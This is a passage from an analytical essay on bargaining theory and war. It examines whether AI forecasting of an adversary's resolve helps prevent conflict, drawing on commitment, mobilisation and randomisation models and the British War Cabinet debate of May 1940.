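A does better with the analysis in both cases, so it would want the system even where using it creates a risk of war. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2016) reaches a similar conclusion about decisions in general, that better prediction allows people to take riskier ones. In the second case, A's gain comes from a soft B, which would have received 0.35 of the stake without the analysis but gets 0.16 on average with it.

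A perfect forecast would prevent war in both cases, because A would offer each type exactly what it needed. A weak forecast might change nothing. If it could only move A's estimate from 0.60 to 0.62 or 0.50, A would make the low offer either way, and the chance of war would still be 60%. Forecasts are dangerous when they are good enough to persuade a cautious government to gamble but still leave some doubt.

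The effect of better forecasting depends on what the government would have done without it. Argentina gambled in 1982 that Britain would not fight for the Falklands, and a better estimate of British resolve might have dissuaded it from invading. A government that already makes generous offers needs such an estimate less and may demand more if it has one.

AI early warning systems would make surprise attacks harder, as satellites seem to have done, but a system that found an enemy's hidden nuclear weapons could make a first strike more tempting. With better prediction, a great power might judge a small rival more accurately and make fewer offers that the rival would refuse. The same tools might also let it anticipate the rival's moves in battle, which would reduce the great power's losses in a war. Two great powers might learn much less about each other, because each would try to hide from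 the other's system.

Forecasts of public opinion could make some threats easier to believe. If A could tell that B's voters cared deeply about an island, B's leader could make a credible threat of war in private, without a public commitment that would be hard to back out of. This would work only if the voters' views were stable. Forecasts would do less to restrain a leader who wanted a war for domestic reasons, such as uniting the country behind him, because he might gain politically even from a war he expected to lose.

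### Prediction and judgement

A cannot decide how much risk to take from a forecast of B's resolve alone. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argue that AI makes statistical prediction cheaper but is not a simple substitute for human decision-making. Prediction uses data to estimate something unknown, while judgement determines why the prediction matters. A National Interest essay on the research, *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, gives the example of an AI system that may predict rain, while a person has to decide whether avoiding it is worth carrying an umbrella.

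In the one-offer example, the 0.60 chance that B is tough is a prediction. The payoffs, such as the 0.50 that A gets from war, depend partly on judgement. Suppose A's leaders think harder about the deaths in a war and decide that war would cost them 0.2 of the stake instead of 0.1. The low offer is then worth 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.60, less than the 0.65 from the safe offer. A's leaders would now make the safe offer, although the predicted chance that B is tough is still 0.60.

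In *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb study the same kind of choice, between a safe action and a risky one whose payoff depends on an unknown fact. They use "judgement" to mean working out the payoffs, which takes effort for each possible situation. They find that prediction and judgement each make the other more valuable as long as judgement is not too difficult. Judgement may be very difficult for a government deciding whether to risk war, because the government has to weigh lives against territory.

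Goldfarb and Lindsay think easier prediction makes good data and clear judgement more valuable, but that both may be too scarce in war, so they expect conflicts involving AI to bring significant uncertainty and controversy. Their argument is about military organisations in general, but it applies strongly to resolve because B's resolve depends partly on B's own judgement. To predict whether B will fight, A has to predict how much B will decide the stake is worth.

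### Data that governments can shape

A government that knows a rival is analysing its public data has a reason to change the data. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this kind of interference, and predict in their abstract (reproduced in Mind Matters' *Study*, 2022) that data and judgement will become attractive targets in strategic competition.

The system that moved A's estimate from 0.60 to 0.90 or 0.15 would classify 90% of tough opponents and 15% of soft ones as resolved. Soft opponents might learn to write speeches and publish polls that mislead the system more often. A can still rely on a "resolved" result if it knows the share of soft opponents misclassified and that share is no higher than 81%. Above that rate, a "resolved" result no longer raises A's estimate above 0.625, so A makes the low offer whatever the analysis finds, and the chance of war returns to 60%.

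If A doesn't notice the manipulation, the chance of war stays at 6%, even if every soft opponent fools the system. A gives soft opponents more of the stake than it needs to. But if A suspects bluffing in this example, a war that the analysis would have prevented can still happen.

Bluffing would be easier if both sides could buy the same AI system. B could run the system on drafts of its own speeches and keep the versions that made it look most determined. A government that wanted to surprise its opponent could use the same method to look weak. China also made itself look weak in Korea, though by other means.

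Some data are harder to fake than others. A bluffing government can give a speech for almost nothing, but it has to use real money to keep spending on a province for years. The public's reaction to real casualties is even harder to stage, although a government can censor reports of it. That reaction appears only after the fighting has started, so the most reliable data often come too late to prevent the war. An inspector admitted under the kind of conditional promise discussed earlier might see private orders that are missing from public data.

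### Two advisers with the same data

If A and B each had an AI adviser that read the same public data, the two advisers would probably agree more readily about power than about resolve. Both could count tanks in satellite photographs and check their methods against the results of past battles. Katagiri and Min note that American officials in the Cold War understood Soviet capabilities much better than Soviet resolve, because weapons were more tangible and easier to spy on. The advisers could still disagree about an army's quality, or make the same mistake about it, as many forecasters did about Russia's army in 2022.

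Resolve has no natural unit, and the advisers might weigh the same facts differently because they define it differently. Suppose B gave up a distant island two years ago and now faces a demand for a province near its capital. An adviser that treats resolve as a lasting trait might estimate a 30% chance that B will stand firm, while one that looks mainly at the stakes might estimate 80%. With a cut-off of 62.5%, A would gamble on the first estimate and play safe on the second. If A played safe and B accepted, nobody would learn which adviser was right.

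Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, considers a similar problem in a possible conflict between humans and AI systems. He argues that the two sides might make very different predictions because they analyse data differently. He also suggests that both sides might find a question difficult in the same way, and so agree about the odds. Rival governments whose AI advisers came from the same company might agree for this reason, but they could also share errors.

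Payne's results suggest that different AI systems can have different biases. On average, GPT-5.2's forecasts of its opponents' actions were 43 points too low, while Gemini's were 55 points too high. The two didn't face the same opponents, so these results don't directly test how they would interpret the same evidence. A better test would be to give several systems identical records of a crisis and ask each about power and resolve.

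Disagreement about power threatens a settlement more directly, because it can create mutual optimism. If A's adviser estimates A's chance of winning at 0.7 and B's adviser estimates it at 0.5, a division can be acceptable to both sides only if their combined costs of war are at least 0.2 of the stake. They could settle if both accepted the same estimate, whichever it was.

If B has already decided how much it minds losses, it doesn't need an adviser to tell it. A disagreement between the advisers about B's resolve therefore doesn't remove the bargaining range by itself. A can still cause a war by offering too little, but only because its own estimate of B's resolve is wrong. In a contest of endurance, however, the odds of winning depend on resolve, so advisers who disagree about resolve also disagree about the odds.

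A single adviser that both governments trusted might therefore do more for peace by estimating power than by estimating resolve. An arbitrator needs only agreed odds of victory to propose a peaceful division. It would be hard to build an adviser that both sides trusted, since neither may be able to check how the system reached its estimate, and the side rated weaker would have a reason to reject it.

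## Whether a leader's own choice puts resolve beyond forecasting

Whether a government fights on is partly a decision that its leader makes during the crisis. This suggests an argument that nobody can forecast his resolve before he decides. Outside analysis can discover only what exists, and until the leader makes the decision, there is none for a spy or an AI adviser to discover.

Leaders often have not decided in advance how much they will sacrifice. American leaders in 1965 had not settled how many deaths they would accept in Vietnam, and both sides changed their plans as the war went on. But some decisions are easy to predict. Almost any government would refuse to hand over its capital city, and its rivals know this without analysis. A leader's choice is hardest to forecast when the reasons for fighting and for yielding are closely balanced.

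Much of what will produce a leader's decision exists before he makes it. In *Military Threats*, Slantchev describes a leader who faces an ultimatum. He prefers to wait if there is at least a 50% chance that his rival won't attack, and to strike first otherwise. He plans to wait, then learns that an attack is almost certain, and strikes. Only his estimate has changed, though he may seem to have become more resolved. An analyst who knew his preferences could have predicted how he would react to the news, but would still have had to predict the news.

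The argument's weakest step is inferring that nobody can forecast the decision because nobody can discover it. Airlines sell more tickets than they have seats because they can forecast how many passengers won't turn up, including some who haven't yet changed their plans. A bargainer also needs only a probability. In the one-offer example with hidden resolve, A thought there was a 60% chance that B was tough. Suppose instead that B has no fixed type and its leader will decide when he hears the offer. There is a 60% chance that he will refuse 0.10 of the stake, but he will certainly accept 0.35. The low offer is still worth 0.66 to A and the safe offer 0.65, so A still makes the low offer, and war follows 60% of the time.

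The two cases differ in how much more A could learn. If B is already either tough or soft, a perfect spy would let A offer 0.35 to a tough B and 0.10 to a soft one, for an average payoff of 0.75. If B's leader is undecided, no spy can raise A's average payoff above 0.66. B can't reveal its decision with a costly signal either, because it doesn't yet know what it will do. A leader's indecision therefore limits how accurate a forecast can be, but severely only when the decision is evenly balanced. A leader with a 95% chance of refusing is almost as predictable as one who has already decided to refuse.

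There are stronger versions of the argument, in which a leader changes his own resolve or deliberately makes himself hard to predict.

### Binding oneself

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling 1956) describes how a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house can make it true that he won't pay more than $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, so he would rather lose the house. A seller who knows about the bet has to accept $16,000 or keep the house. Schelling concluded that commitments change the "true" reservation prices for all practical purposes. These prices correspond to minimum acceptable shares in the bargaining model.

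A soft B could do the same. It values war at 0.10 of the stake, so it would normally accept an offer of 0.10. Suppose its leader arranges to suffer a disgrace at home, equivalent to losing 0.25 of the stake, if he accepts less than 0.35. An offer of 0.34 would then be worth only 0.09 to him, so he would fight. A gets 0.65 by offering 0.35 and only 0.50 from war, so A should offer 0.35, which is 0.25 more than B would normally accept. If A relied on a perfect estimate of how resolved B was before the commitment, it would offer 0.10 and get a war.

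But A could have foreseen that B would bind itself. If A yields, B gains 0.25. If A doesn't, B gets 0.10 from war, the same as it would have got from A's low offer. So B will bind itself if it can, and a forecaster has to find out whether it can.

Schelling gives examples of how negotiators commit themselves. Union officials stir up their members before wage talks until the officials would lose their jobs if they accepted less than they demanded. The American executive branch may negotiate under a law that Congress can't change in time. An outsider can study such arrangements. The side making a commitment has no reason to hide it, because it works only if the other side knows about it.

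The strength of a commitment is harder to judge, and Schelling notes that it may not be entirely clear to either party. In September 2022, President Putin held a ceremony to claim four regions of Ukraine that his army only partly controlled. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, say that he made a successful commitment if giving up the claim would now hurt him so much that he wouldn't do it. The ceremony was public, but how much it would hurt him depends on how Russians would react to a retreat that hasn't happened.

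Both sides may also bind themselves. If A has committed itself to keeping at least 0.90 of the stake and B to getting at least 0.35, no division can satisfy both. They fight, although A would rather have kept 0.65 than fought, and B would rather have accepted any share of at least 0.10. In the 1750s, the French and British governments sent expeditions and built forts in the Ohio River Valley to claim it. According to a historian whom Baliga and Sjöström cite, neither wanted a war, but their forces clashed after local commanders took unforeseen steps, and neither government could back down.

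Baliga and Sjöström analyse this danger with a model based on the economist Vincent Crawford's 1982 model. Each side decides whether to make a demand and try to bind itself to it, without knowing whether the attempt will work. Suppose that each side holds half of a stake worth 1, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 0.2 by fighting, whoever wins. War is then worth 0.3 to each, so if only one side succeeds in binding itself, it can demand 0.7. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, one side's average results are as follows.

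| | The other side does nothing | The other side tries to commit |
|---|---|---|
| This side does nothing | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| This side tries to commit | 0.60 | 0.45 |

If trying costs less than 0.05, each side does better by trying, whatever the other side does. Both sides therefore try, and war follows in the 25% of cases where both succeed. On average, each side gets 0.45 minus the cost of trying, whereas it would have got 0.50 if neither had tried.

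Neither side has any secrets in this model. Before the attempts, nobody knows whether either side will be able to back down, but anyone who understands the situation can calculate that the chance of war is 25%. Commitment therefore makes the outcome uncertain, but observers can still forecast the probability of war.

When leaders choose whether to commit, a forecaster should interpret the costs of war differently. In a second version of the model, each side's cost of trying to commit is private and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. When war costs each side 0.2, each side tries to commit 40% of the time, and the chance of war is 4%. If war becomes more destructive and costs each side 0.3, these figures rise to about 55% and 7%, because an uncommitted rival will concede more to avoid a worse war, which makes commitment more rewarding. When resolve is fixed, higher costs usually make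 war less likely.

Crawford also studied the case where each side privately knows how much it would lose by backing down. According to Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, he found that the two sides may fail to agree, and that some risk of failure is unavoidable when large losses from backing down are unlikely. Presumably each side is then tempted to make a large demand because it expects its rival to be able to back down.

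### Mobilising an army

Military preparations can also turn a government that would have yielded into one that will fight. In most models of deterrence, a threat is either credible or not before the crisis begins, and the question is how the two sides communicate this. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005), both sides choose how many forces to mobilise. Mobilising costs money that a side can't recover whether or not it fights, but it improves that side's odds of winning a war.

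In one of his examples, rescaled here, a defender holds land worth 60 to it and 50 to a challenger. The defender would lose 20 by fighting and the challenger 1, in addition to what each spends on mobilising. However many troops the defender raises, war leaves it with a net loss of at least 2, so it would rather give up the land, for a result of zero, than mobilise and fight.

But suppose the defender spends 37 on mobilising. If it then gives up the land, it loses 37. If it fights, it loses about 5 on average, so it will now fight. The challenger can no longer expect to gain from a war, so it leaves the defender alone. The defender keeps land worth 60 after spending 37, a gain of 23.

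An analyst who had measured the defender's resolve before the crisis would have correctly concluded that the defender preferred surrender to war, but wrongly predicted that it would yield. The mistake would be to treat resolve as fixed, when the defender changed its own resolve by mobilising. An analyst who knew how much both sides valued the land and what war would cost them could have predicted that the defender would mobilise.

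Uncertainty makes mobilisation less reliable. If the defender knows only that the land is worth between 0 and 100 to the challenger, it does best by spending 25, and what happens next depends on the challenger.

| Value of the land to the challenger | What the challenger does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 36 | Stays out of the dispute | The defender keeps the land |
| 36 to 55 | Mobilises just enough to fight well | War |
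| Above 55 | Spends 50, enough to make the defender give way | The challenger gets the land without a war |

The overall chance of war is 19%. The most dangerous challengers are those that value the land moderately, enough to fight for it but not enough to pay for a force that would frighten the defender into leaving. Forecasts that equated a higher resolve score with more danger would be wrong about these cases. Better knowledge of whether each side will fight wouldn't be enough to prevent the war either, because by the time it starts, both threats are credible and both sides know it. The defender needed to know how much the challenger valued the land before deciding how much to spend.

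### Choosing at random

A leader may do best to choose a move at random if the enemy could profit from predicting it. In the earlier example based on Lindsey's model, B would win a war with probability 0.5 if A guarded the right front and 0.8 if A guarded the wrong one. If B chooses between two fronts by tossing a coin, A cannot predict the choice, however good its analysts are. A will then guard the wrong front half of the time, and B will win with probability 0.65. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues for this reason that even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant share of the time.

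Two rational opponents may be unable to learn even the probabilities of each other's actions. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Foster and Young illustrate this with a game that A and B play every day. Each shows one side of a penny. If the pennies match, B buys A a treat, and if they don't, A buys B one. The treat is ice cream, a milk shake or potato chips, depending on which sides they showed, and neither player knows how much the other likes each of these.

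Suppose A predicts that B will show tails, and so shows tails too. If B foresees this, she will show heads, and A's prediction will be wrong. Both predictions can be right only if at least one player intends to randomise and the other knows the odds.

A rational player randomises only if heads and tails look equally good to her. Suppose B has watched A's past moves and thinks A will show heads with probability 0.127. B will randomise only if her tastes make the two sides exactly equally good at that probability. If her liking for each treat could be any number within a range, the chance of this is zero. So B picks one side for certain, as does A, and at least one of them has predicted badly.

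This reasoning covers players who care only about the next round. Foster and Young's theorem extends it to players who plan ahead, whatever they believed at the start and however they learn from past moves. In games like this one, at least one player never learns to predict the opponent and makes substantially wrong forecasts in a positive fraction of rounds.

The theorem limits what rivals can learn from each other's actions alone, so it doesn't cover a government that has spies or has read the other side's orders. It also concerns the players' own predictions. Foster and Young note that an outside observer may still find regular patterns in the players' average behaviour. When players learn in certain simple ways, for example, the share of heads over many rounds settles at the equilibrium odds even though neither player can predict the next move.

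Crises also differ from matching pennies, where being predictable always hurts a player. A resolved B usually wants A to predict that it will fight, because A will then make a better offer. Randomising is more useful for hiding a plan of attack, which affects military power. It can also help a soft B, which may sometimes refuse a poor offer to pass as tough. But in models of such bluffing, A knows how often a soft B will refuse and allows for this in its offers, even though it can't predict any single refusal.

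### When the leader learns the forecast

A leader who hears that he is expected to back down may stand firm to prove the forecasters wrong. A forecaster can sometimes allow for this reaction in the forecast she publishes, so publishing a forecast need not make it wrong.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that B's leader will stand firm if he hears no forecast. If he hears that he is certain to yield, wounded pride raises the chance to 90%. If he hears that he is certain to stand firm, he feels less need to prove himself and the chance falls to 40%. Between these extremes, the chance falls by 5 percentage points for every 10-point rise in the forecast. Publishing a forecast of 70% would lower the chance to 55%, making the forecast wrong. A published forecast of 60% would be accurate, because the chance would then be 60%.

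A correct forecast always exists if small changes in the forecast produce only small changes in behaviour. This can be shown on a graph with the published forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting chance on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 100%. A correct forecast is a point on the diagonal, where the two are equal. The line showing the leader's reaction starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge and ends on or below it at the right edge. If the line has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

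There may be no such point if the leader's reaction changes abruptly. Suppose he always stands firm when the published chance that he will do so is below 50%, and always yields when it is 50% or more. Any figure the forecaster publishes will then be wrong. But she could publish 70% and privately predict that he will yield. His reaction makes an accurate public forecast impossible, but she can still predict his behaviour perfectly if she keeps her prediction private. The stakes also limit how contrary a leader will be, since few would give up a province just to prove a forecast wrong.

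More than one forecast can also be correct. Suppose an army has a 90% chance of holding out if its soldiers hear that it will probably hold, and a 10% chance if they hear that it will probably collapse. Either forecast, 90% or 10%, would be accurate if published. The Afghan garrisons of 2021 may have been in this position. An agency then can't choose between the forecasts on accuracy alone, and its choice helps to decide the war.

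Governments usually keep their forecasts secret, but a low offer from A shows that it doubts B's resolve. B's leader may then refuse, out of pride, terms he would otherwise have accepted. A therefore needs to estimate how likely B is to refuse a particular offer, given what B will infer from it. The bargaining model already includes that probability, although most versions leave out pride.

### Predicting one's own decision

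Philosophers have long disagreed about whether someone who is still deciding what to do can assign probabilities to his own options. Those who say he cannot often argue from the idea that a person's beliefs show in the bets he would accept. Suppose a leader who is deciding whether to surrender can bet on what he will do. He can win by choosing the option he bet on, so his willingness to bet on "no surrender" shows what he is inclined to do rather than how likely he thinks it is. On this view, someone who estimates the probability of his own choice has stopped treating it as his to make.

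Their opponents reply that people do make such predictions. Someone still weighing a job offer may say that she will probably turn it down, because she knows how she has decided in the past. She may also need an estimate to plan, for example to decide whether to start looking for a house in the new city. Bets are only one way to measure belief, and a poor one whenever the bettor controls the result. This reply seems right about most ordinary decisions, although further thought may change the estimate.

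Whoever is right, an outsider can still forecast the leader's decision. An analyst in another country can't win a bet on the decision by making it herself, so her odds can express her belief in the ordinary way. She may even predict his decision better than he can, if she has studied how he behaved under pressure in the past and he prefers not to think about it.

The dispute does cast doubt on leaders' own statements about what they would do. Schelling describes a buyer who feels firmly resolved not to pay more than a certain price because he is convinced the seller will give way. If the seller does, the buyer can say he wasn't bluffing, but he may never have known what he would have done if the seller had held out. Similarly, a leader may sincerely say he will fight because he believes he won't have to.

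### The British War Cabinet in May 1940

In late May 1940, the German army was defeating France, and most of the British troops there were retreating to Dunkirk. From 26 to 28 May, Britain's five-member War Cabinet met nine times and debated whether to approach Italy, which was still neutral, about mediating with Hitler. Lord Halifax, the Foreign Secretary, wanted to find out whether Britain could get terms that preserved its independence. Winston Churchill, who had been prime minister for just over two weeks, opposed the approach, and the government decided to fight on.

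Churchill and Halifax disagreed less than their reputations suggest. Halifax would have rejected terms that threatened British independence. Churchill told his colleagues that he would gladly give up Malta, Gibraltar and some African colonies to escape the crisis, but he thought Hitler would never agree to that. They disagreed mainly about what Hitler would offer and what would happen if Britain asked. Churchill argued that if Britain entered talks and then walked out over the terms, its determination to fight would be gone. If he was right, the decision to negotiate would itself have reduced British resolve.

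A well-informed foreign analyst could have known much of this in advance. Britain's independence was at stake, its navy was strong and its air force was still fighting. The Labour Party had just joined the government, and its two members of the War Cabinet had little sympathy for an approach to Hitler. Churchill had spent years warning against concessions to Germany. With access to secret papers, the analyst would also have known that the heads of the armed forces thought Britain could hold out if its air force survived and the United States gave full economic support.

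Nobody could have found the result of the debate in those papers. Neville Chamberlain, the previous prime minister, still led the largest party and was undecided at first, but he moved towards Churchill's position over the three days. On 28 May, Churchill spoke to about 25 ministers outside the War Cabinet. Their strong support allowed him to return to the War Cabinet and end the discussion. The rescue at Dunkirk can't explain the decision, because only about 25,000 of the roughly 338,000 soldiers eventually saved had been evacuated by the end of that day.

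The choice of prime minister may have mattered more than the debate. When Chamberlain prepared to resign on 9 May, many Conservatives preferred Halifax, who declined partly because he sat in the House of Lords. Suppose an analyst thought each man had an even chance of getting the job, and estimated that a Churchill government would have a 90% chance of refusing to seek terms and a Halifax government 50%. Her forecast of a refusal would have been 70% on 9 May and 90% on the evening of 10 May, after the news that Churchill was prime minister.

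These percentages are invented, and hindsight may make 90% look more reasonable than it was. Halifax came close to resigning during the debate, and if Chamberlain had gone with him, the government might have fallen. What Halifax would have achieved as prime minister is also uncertain, since Italy was about to enter the war and Hitler might have demanded too much. But the example separates the choice of prime minister, which became public within a day, from a debate that no outsider could follow. Much of the uncertainty about a country's resolve may be about who will lead it, which a forecaster can treat as a separate question.

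### How much room choice has

Kertzer's theory that resolve comes from how a person's temperament interacts with the situation fits this case fairly well. Halifax and Churchill faced the same situation with the same information, so their differences probably came partly from temperament. Churchill was much more willing to take risks and cared more about the dishonour of asking for terms.

The situation mattered too. In July, Hitler made a public appeal for peace, and Halifax rejected it in a radio broadcast. By then most of the army was home and the government had publicly promised to fight on. A forecaster who had labelled Halifax as lacking resolve in May would have been wrong two months later.

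On this theory, a leader's choice is what someone with his temperament does in his situation, not a separate factor, so an outsider who understood both could in principle forecast it. In practice, temperament is hard to judge from a distance, especially when a leader is new and has made few decisions under pressure. The situation can also change before he decides. Even someone who perfectly understood each member of a cabinet might not be able to predict who would persuade whom.

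Part of a leader's behaviour will remain unexplained after an analyst has taken all of this into account. That part could equally be free choice, chance or some unmeasured feature of the leader's temperament. An outside observer can't tell which it is, and a forecaster doesn't need to. The size of the unexplained part does matter for a forecast, and it varies from one decision to another. It is probably largest when a cabinet is evenly split, and an analyst may be able to see the split even if she can't tell which side will win.
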